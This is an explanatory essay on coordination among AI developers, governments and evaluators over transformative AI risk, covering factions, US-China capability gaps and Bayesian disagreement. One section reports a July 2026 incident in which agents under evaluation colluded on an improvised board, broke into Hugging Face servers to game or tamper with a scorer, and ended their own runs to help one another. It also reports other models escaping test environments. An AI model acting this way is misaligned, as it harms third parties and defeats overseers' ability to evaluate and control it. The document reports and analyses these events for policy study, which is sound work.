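# Coordination between AI developers and governments on the risks of transformative AI: factions, conflicting prior beliefs and outside influence

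## Who has to act together, and on what

Transformative AI is AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating most research. Companies in the United States and China are competing to build it. Anthropic, one of those companies, associates the term with "a country of geniuses in a data center" and believes this level may be close. Some of these companies' leaders also believe that such systems could do catastrophic harm. To limit the harm, developers, governments and the independent evaluators who test AI systems would have to act together, and each would have to accept restrictions that would put it at a disadvantage if it accepted them alone.

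The harms include loss of control and misuse. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to do harm, for example to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors that then do the same, is not itself a harm, but it leaves people less time to test each generation before the next arrives. It is called "full" when no human takes part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI had become better at building AI.

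Developers' choices affect both main risks, misuse and loss of control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei links misuse to the safeguards a developer installs and tests. He links loss of control to how carefully the developer trains a model, how well it can look inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

### The actors

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. The American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its London-based laboratory, Google DeepMind), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI, also called SpaceXAI. They are not all equally advanced. A portfolio manager quoted in Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) would not say that xAI and Meta had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic, and a Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind.

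China's developers include large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and younger firms such as DeepSeek, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens in China. An agreement would therefore need many more signatories from China than from the United States, and the companies that had to sign could change from year to year. Most Chinese developers also publish the weights of their best models, which are the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download, alter and run the model, and its developer cannot take it back. So far, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to *China's AI runs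 on American chips*, by the research and careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

The American company Nvidia is not a frontier developer, but it designs most of the advanced chips for training AI, and all frontier developers depend on such chips. Any government that wants to slow a rival depends on controlling them, and the United States restricts the sale of the best ones to China. Chinese developers got around these export controls by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia until the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules, and Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases as a result, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

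The governments of the United States and China matter most, because their countries are far ahead of all others in AI development, as the research organisation Epoch AI notes in *Geopolitics of AI*. Neither has had much reason to bind itself by treaty. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues that the United States sees no point in constraining its companies that way when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training processes. The European Union has a comprehensive law, the AI Act, but few frontier companies to apply it to, and it set aside only €1 billion to implement it. Britain promised regulation and then concentrated on attracting American investment.

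Britain runs one of the leading AI evaluators, the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In July 2026 the two jointly tested a Chinese model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The best-known evaluator outside government is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own and investigates cases in which they misbehave. Public evaluators mostly lack the power to compel disclosure, so they rely on what companies report about themselves or on access that companies grant voluntarily. The companies have the best information about the risk, but they also have the most to lose from limits.

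### Why one developer's caution is not enough

A developer that gets ahead by moving fast gains customers and investment, and a state gains military and economic advantage, but an accident could harm anyone. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality.

Suppose, for example, that releasing a model three months early is worth $5 billion to its developer and adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident that costs the world $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, twice the gain, so the early release is bad for society. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, its own expected cost is $1 billion, so it still expects to profit from releasing early.

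Legal liability is supposed to close this difference by making the developer pay for more of the harm. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, contends that liability already makes badly behaved systems expensive for their developers. Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional writing in The New Indian Express, replies that liability works only after the event and that nobody can insure a catastrophe. Liability also deters the largest accidents least, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

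A careful developer also cannot fix the problem by holding back on its own, since a competitor can release a similar model shortly afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities for about a year after March 2023, but no model since has held it for much more than three months. A leading developer that delays a release loses its lead and may give the public only a few extra weeks.

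### How close the competitors are

The size of these leads affects how long anyone could slow down without being overtaken. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's version of the rule, which is that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

The gaps between the American companies are small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic scored 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Arena's scale resembles the rating system in chess, so a 22-point difference means that the top model would win about 53 of every 100 votes against the fourth.

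The most useful estimates of the gap between the United States and China give the number of months since American models reached the level that Chinese models have now. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14, in data that run to about the end of 2025. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours put the lag at six and a half months, although the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. AISI's estimate was shorter for cyber tasks, on which leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV. Tom's Hardware reported in November that tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models could widen the gap to nine months.

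Other measures show a much smaller or much larger gap. The Next Web (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 per cent from the Stanford index. The figure appears to be the 39 points between Anthropic's best model and ByteDance's on Arena, where people vote on chat answers, divided by ByteDance's score of 1,464. This percentage means little, because the scale, like a chess rating, has an arbitrary zero. A lead of 39 points amounts to winning about 56 votes in 100. In October the state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of around 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But when AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on cyberattacks, it scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). People who vote on chat answers reward fluency and helpfulness, which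 Chinese developers have largely matched. Hard technical tasks separate the models more, and those tasks matter more for the risks described above.

Even the estimates in months are rough. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to about 26 days. The average gap between open-weight and closed models in 2026 is eight points, which would make the delay nearly seven months, but Epoch AI's own count is four months. The two figures can differ because progress comes in jumps, and a sudden release can widen the gap in points without changing how long the follower took to reach its present level. The evidence probably doesn't support anything more precise than a lead of "about half a year".

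Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it felt able to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Anthropic argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if the United States stops chip smuggling and the copying of its models. Anthropic would gain from both measures.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 gave the discussion of loss of control a concrete case. OpenAI was running several of its models on ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents (models that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves) have to attack deliberately vulnerable programs. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved,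 and the agents rarely gave up even when a task appeared impossible.

Agents that were supposed to work separately began to exchange messages on an improvised board. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, although nobody had told them to. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

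Judging by the agents' written reasoning, their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. This was the investigators' main conclusion, which Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary under the same title. The agents had found a general way to cheat on the test within hours, but had inferred from its published description that the scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others. Agents rarely seemed to aim at deceiving humans. The effort to trick the scorer was useless because OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had reached its answer.

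Cotra called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of unintended behaviour (Defense One, 2026). The investigators found that the agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers" (quoted in SC Media UK, *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*), though the agents' number and persistence seem to have made up for much of their poor judgement.

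Discovery was slow. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI announced its responsibility five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had re-established their message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using such a board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. The incident meets half of the definition of loss of control, because the agents acted against their operators' intentions but OpenAI could still stop them once it noticed.

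The independent evidence is also limited. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from a single week. Their agreement with the company did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards or the full extent of the breach. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that models had escaped test environments and broken into outside systems, according to The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. In a milder case, described in the same article and attributed to a private security firm, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of an AISI test environment but did not try to attack other companies' websites. Neither Moonshot nor AISI had commented on the firm's account. OpenAI expects many other models, including freely available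 ones, to become as capable soon. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for developers to limit the pace of progress where safeguards lag behind.

### Three obstacles

Agreement that something should be done has so far led to little joint action, for different kinds of reasons. The first is factions, which are organised groups inside a body that must decide jointly, each pursuing its own aim against the others. Factions can agree completely about the danger and still fight over who gains from a rule. According to Sinha, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called President Trump in August 2026 and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the three leading laboratories.

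Conflicting priors can block a decision even among people who want the same thing. A prior is the probability a person assigns to a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. Writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the Hugging Face incident a major warning shot and perhaps the last one. A few weeks later, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". The two may well have different aims, but someone who starts out thinking catastrophe is very unlikely can read the same report, note that nobody was hurt, and barely change their mind.

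Outside influence is pressure on a decision from parties that have no vote in it. It includes open lobbying as well as manipulation, which works by deceiving its target or bypassing the target's judgement. Chatham House cites the digital industry's annual spending on lobbying in Brussels, which rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, to $175 million. The obstacles can overlap. For example, the telephone calls to Trump were lobbying by a faction within the industry.

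## Factions: who is divided from whom, and over what

A faction is an organised group with its own aim inside a body that has to decide jointly. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI acted as a faction in the American AI industry when their heads stopped the plan for a self-regulator. In *Federalist No. 10* (1787), James Madison, later the US president, used the word more harshly, for groups that acted against other citizens' rights or the interests of the whole community. That judgement is better left out of the definition, because people usually disagree about whether a group harms others in this way.

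Factions are distinct from differences of opinion, interest groups and temporary coalitions. Two engineers may disagree about whether a model is safe and both accept what their colleagues decide. New evidence can settle their disagreement, but it cannot settle a fight between factions over who gains from a rule. An interest group has an aim and an organisation but stands outside the body that makes the decision. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, for example, has no vote in Congress or at OpenAI, so it has to persuade people who do. In a temporary coalition, groups with separate aims work together on one demand and have no further obligations to each other afterwards.

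The same people can belong to more than one of these kinds of group. Safety researchers, for example, can be a faction inside Anthropic and an interest group when they petition the US government. No single body decides how fast the world develops AI, so most groups in the public dispute are only camps, meaning people who give similar answers to the main questions. Some members of each camp help make decisions, but many have no part in them.

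### The questions in dispute

People disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how fast AI should advance, who should decide that, whether developers should publish model weights, and how to treat China. People who agree on one of these questions may disagree on the others. For example, the American lead over China is short, and people draw opposite conclusions from that. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, argues that rushed regulation would lose the race to China, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that making superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, safe would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is nowhere near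 that long, so he thinks the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

The dispute about model weights is partly about who decides. Nobody can recall published weights, so people who want to be able to stop AI have a reason to oppose publishing the most capable models, even if they distrust the companies that would keep the weights.

### Those who want to halt or slow development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that helped found the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. It holds that human extinction is the default result of building superintelligence. Its president, Nate Soares, puts the chance that AI will cause extinction within a decade above 50 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings*. He wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and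 researchers to work instead on specialised systems, such as those for cancer research. He argues that a sufficiently capable system could develop aims that conflict with ours, evade oversight and gather the resources to operate without us. People might then get no chance to learn from the first serious failure.

Some members of this camp think a slowdown is not enough. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence worldwide but let other AI development continue. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti claims that slowing down would do nothing about the risk of extinction. That claim is too strong, because researchers could use the extra time to make the systems safer. It would be right only if they could not solve the problem in that time.

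Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. Daniel Eth, whom the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. The case for pacing is that most of the added danger comes from a sudden acceleration once AI automates AI research. Without that acceleration, progress would still be fast by historical standards, and people would still get better medicine and science. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considers safety measures worthwhile even though they would slow progress.

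Amodei, the best-known advocate of pacing, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that it can be built safely, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders were determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. The question whose answer would change both men's views is how long it takes to learn to make superintelligence safe. A domestic slowdown might be enough if this takes one or two years of careful work, but only an agreement that includes China can provide many years.

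A pause could also be hard to reverse. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress comes from better chips and rising investment, and that investment depends on momentum. wolajacy thinks investors scare easily, so a pause would probably turn into an "AI winter", a long period with little money for AI. wolajacy also considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. But the argument about investment assumes that investors would not come back. They might if governments announced in advance what would end the pause, although nobody has tried this on an industry this large.

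Team Human, a campaign fronted by popular YouTube creators, takes a position between a halt and a slowdown. According to *#TeamHuman*, its supporters sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The organisers also back the demand that nobody build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public consents. They want governments to track AI chips as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons, and an international watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

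The creators have more than 300 million subscriptions between them, but Diario TI notes in *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) that this figure is not a count of separate people or signatures. The campaign says that nobody paid the creators to join, but acknowledges that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, separately sponsors some videos on AI safety. The nonprofit also plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

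### Those who oppose new limits

President Trump wants the United States to beat China and sees no need for industry guardrails. Johnson said industries can "self-regulate". Vice President JD Vance argued that the companies building the most advanced models already have the power to prevent bad outcomes, and told them, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop" (The Week quotes all three). Vance has a point, since no law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to train another model. But a company that stopped on its own would not stop its competitors, which is why the companies ask for rules that bind everyone. Miotti cites Vance's remark as a sign of growing support for a ban, although Vance was arguing that the companies could deal with the danger themselves.

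David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, objects to the cost of regulation. In an Axios article that Ya Libnan republished, he says Amodei's plan amounts to regulatory capture, because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs when their product is a single family of models. If a risk assessment costs $1 million per model, for example, a laboratory with one main model pays $1 million, but a small firm that adapts 50 models for different customers pays $50 million. The objection is much stronger against a rule that covers every model than against one that covers only the most capable. Safety advocates reply that small models carry risks too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

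### Open models, corporate power and present harms

Start-ups and defenders of open models fear that a few companies will control AI. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that under Amodei's plan a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would agree on the standards and the speed limit for AI development. He also opposed exempting them from antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between competitors (Huamani and Chan). Gomez has a commercial interest because he competes with these laboratories, but his objection doesn't depend on that, because companies that may legally agree to slow down could also use their meetings to keep others out.

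Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for publishing weights in his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He said that openness spreads power more widely and lets many outsiders examine a model for faults. Both are real advantages, but outsiders who find a fault cannot repair copies that others have already downloaded. A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

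Other critics focus on the harm that AI and its owners are already doing. The campaign organisation Ekō, in *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), objects to surveillance, products that addict children, disinformation and higher energy bills, and accuses billionaires such as Musk and Altman of treating the world as a laboratory. These critics' case does not depend on a forecast about superintelligence. They can also argue that companies that do not answer for today's harms are unlikely to answer for greater ones. Like Sacks, they distrust the leading developers, but unlike him, they want more regulation. Both he and they could therefore oppose an agreement that the developers wrote.

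### Divisions inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on tools, both technical and institutional, that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development as AI automates more of it. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. They argued that the world might need to buy time, that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together did not exist.

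The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,386 by early October. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the initiative (CNA, *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*).

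Support varied widely between employers. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a count from the first evening:

| Employer | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The figures are rough, because they come from a text search of the list and from LinkedIn's staff numbers. Many Meta employees also signed, but xAI was conspicuously absent. Senior researchers signed more often than other staff. The count doesn't measure the views of people who didn't sign, who may have stayed off the list because they disagreed, feared for their careers or hadn't been asked.

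thezvi attributes the broad support to careful wording. The authors asked for preparation instead of action, wrote of pacing instead of a pause, and did not spell out the danger of extinction. People could therefore sign without agreeing on how large the risk was or when to act. The same wording leaves the signatories free to split as soon as someone proposes to use the tools, so they are a temporary coalition and not yet a faction. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a reason for signing that did not depend on the government's answer. He wanted to help establish common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. An employee who has privately worried about the pace learns from such a list that hundreds of colleagues worry too, and that they know it of each other.

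Jacob Coxon went further on 8 September, when he resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while those at Anthropic understood them but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him as saying preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities.

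Two Anthropic employees publicly supported him and stayed at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent, though he considered the risk from present models low. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who also leads a safety team, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

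Critics say that such warnings advertise the companies' products and invite regulation that would favour the leaders (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). This explanation fits Coxon poorly. He left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do in future (Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026)). His resignation is good evidence that he and his colleagues are sincerely afraid, but much weaker evidence that they are right. According to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), more senior people had already given the warning in some form at least four times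 since 2023.

By November the argument inside Anthropic and OpenAI had turned to whether to keep training new models at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed people, so her article shows that employees hold these positions but not how many hold each one. Amodei later confirmed part of the story, writing that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

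Some people preferred to keep the strongest models inside the companies. This would protect the public from misuse, but developers could still use the models to build more capable successors, and outsiders would know less about them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Accounts differ on whether the executives in these disputes are less worried than their staff. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, but Marks found more concern among senior people, and Coxon had heard executives express fears in private that they played down in the press. The two sides may well agree about the danger but disagree about whether stopping would reduce it.

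The researchers have power because few people can do their work. Competition between employers pushed the pay of the most sought-after into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also claim some credit for OpenAI's support of a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Curi suggests that OpenAI's tolerance of dissent had limits, since it dismissed three employees on 1 October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI said it dismissed them for a breach of trust, not for dissent.

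These divisions make it harder for a company to negotiate. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a "two-level game", in which a negotiator needs a deal that both the other government and the people at home will accept. An AI company's chief executive is in a similar position if the best researchers can leave over a deal they dislike. One person close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, while a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Putnam also noted that opposition at home can strengthen a negotiator, who can refuse a weak deal by saying it would never pass there.

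### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's staff had already used this power once, on behalf of their chief executive. A nonprofit board controlled the company and had a legal duty to its mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the outside directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

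Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman was back within five days, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept a seat on the board.

The causes of Altman's dismissal are still disputed. Many early accounts described a clash between people who wanted to move fast and people who feared the technology. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and misrepresented things to it, including the company's safety processes. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that trust had broken down, that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct had not required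 it. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. Sutskever testified in 2025, in a lawsuit Musk brought, that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and setting executives against each other.

Toner's account and the law firm's can both be largely true. Directors who believe a chief executive misleads them about safety have lost trust in him and also have a safety problem, even if no particular product alarmed them. The employees' motives are just as hard to separate. Many admired Altman and thought the board had explained itself badly, but they were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but lost because the company was worth little without its staff. To stop a developer, a board or regulator may need the researchers' support as well as legal authority.

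### Allies with opposite motives

In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for an alliance between people who want the same rule for opposite reasons. Baptists publicly argued for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was immoral. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, quietly made money from these laws because their legal competitors had to close.

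Critics of AI regulation compare safety campaigners to the Baptists who supported alcohol bans on principle, and the leading developers to the bootleggers who profited from them. The magazine National Review, for example, distrusted Amodei's and Altman's calls for rules because government control could entrench their companies "as virtual utilities" (The Week). But a company can both believe in a rule and profit from it. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, points out that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he was powerful enough to impose his preferences. Since outsiders cannot observe motives, they can look instead at who still supports a rule after lawmakers change it.

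Such an alliance lasts as long as each side prefers the proposed rule to no rule. Suppose a law requires every developer to pay $50 million a year for safety audits. A large developer might gain $500 million in business from small rivals that cannot afford the audits, while campaigners gain a safer industry, so both support the law. Now suppose lawmakers exempt small developers, which do not train the most dangerous models. The campaigners lose little, but the large developer still pays $50 million and gains no customers. If it still supports the law, shutting out rivals was probably not its main reason. If lawmakers instead ban training the next generation of models, campaigners for a halt get more than they had hoped for, but the developer loses its next product. The alliance then ends, unless the developer fears the race enough to want everyone to stop.

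If a mild law passes first, a developer that wants only mild rules has no further use for the campaigners, who may then lose their strongest ally before they get what they need. Lifland and his colleagues welcomed Amodei's latest essay as a step in the right direction but argued in public that it did not go far enough.

Broad alliances are much easier to build around a short statement than around a law. In October 2025 the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the Democratic foreign policy expert Susan Rice and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton all signed the 30-word call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it (Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*). Signing required little of them, and they did not have to agree on who would enforce the ban. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*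 (2026) include the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO trade union federation, and ControlAI. The declaration addresses concerns of each by combining a conditional ban on superintelligence with demands about jobs, childhood, faith and concentrated power (Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*).

Team Human's creators also signed for different reasons. One cited the Hugging Face attack, another the environment and a third misinformation. A treaty that made AI controllable but allowed ever larger data centres might satisfy the first but disappoint the second.

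The opponents of regulation could also be split. Start-ups such as Cohere share Meta's stated fear that new rules will entrench the leading laboratories. A rule that exempted small companies but bound Meta would address much of the start-ups' complaint and leave Meta to oppose it on its own behalf.

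## Conflicting prior beliefs, and why evidence is slow to settle them

Lawmakers can sometimes satisfy a faction by granting it an exemption, but this does not change anyone's estimate of the danger. People who disagree about the likelihood of a catastrophe can still disagree after seeing a lot of the same evidence, even if they all reason well.

### How evidence changes a belief

A posterior is the probability a person gives a claim once they have updated their prior on a piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem connects the three. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that the claim is true with the chance that it is false:

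posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and Ben thinks there is a 50 per cent chance. Then an incident happens that both consider five times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Ann's odds rise from 1:99 to 5:99, or about 4.8 per cent. Ben's rise from 1:1 to 5:1, or about 83 per cent. Both have updated correctly, but their probabilities are now about 79 percentage points apart instead of 49, and Ben's odds are still 99 times Ann's.

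More evidence would eventually bring their estimates together. After three independent incidents of this strength, Ann would be at 56 per cent and Ben above 99. But real incidents are seldom independent. If a second model escapes from a test environment for the same reason as the first, Ann and Ben learn little from it. They may also disagree about how strong the evidence is. Ann might think that such an escape was 90 per cent likely if AI is dangerous and 60 per cent likely even if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, and her estimate rises from 1 per cent to 1.5.

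Both may also prefer to wait, because each expects the other's estimate to move towards their own. Suppose they agree that a serious incident within five years has a 50 per cent chance of happening if the claim is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. If nothing happens, Ann's estimate falls to about 0.6 per cent and Ben's to 36. Neither can expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction, because the possible rises and falls cancel out when weighted by probability. But Ann, who thinks an incident unlikely, expects Ben's estimate to fall to 41 per cent on average, while Ben expects Ann's to rise to 1.8.

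### Disagreements with other causes

Some people disagree about AI risk because they have seen different evidence. For example, only OpenAI's staff could read the transcripts of agents that misbehaved in its tests. Such disagreements should shrink once people share what they know. If they don't, people probably started from different priors or read the evidence differently.

Other people agree on the probability but disagree about what to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, calls a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable and points out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far less likely and far smaller disasters. The LessWrong author wolajacy would accept a moderate risk of extinction to avoid never building superintelligence. Measuring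 the danger cannot settle that dispute, because it is about values. People with different worries can also support the same policy. Scher and colleagues note that someone could support a halt out of fear of war or mass unemployment, without worrying that AI systems will pursue aims of their own.

People also use the word "catastrophe" for different events. Scher and colleagues quote Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, who in 2023 put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20 per cent. They also quote Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Neither phrase specifies how many people would die, or by when. One listener may think of extinction and another of a long economic depression, so they could argue about Amodei's number even if they expect the same future.

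### Can reasonable people agree to disagree?

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people must have identical posteriors, even if they have seen different evidence and never show it to each other. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* sets out these conditions. The two people must have identical priors and update them by Bayes' theorem, and their posteriors and rationality must be common knowledge between them.

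Suppose two testers each start with a 10 per cent probability that a model is dangerous. One runs a test whose result is five times likelier if the model is dangerous, and moves to 36 per cent. The other runs an independent test whose result is three times likelier if the model is safe, and moves to 3.6 per cent. When they share their numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was, because each knows where the other started. Both then multiply the original odds by 5, divide by 3 and reach 16 per cent. If they had started from different priors without knowing it, neither could have told whether the other's number came from the test or from the prior.

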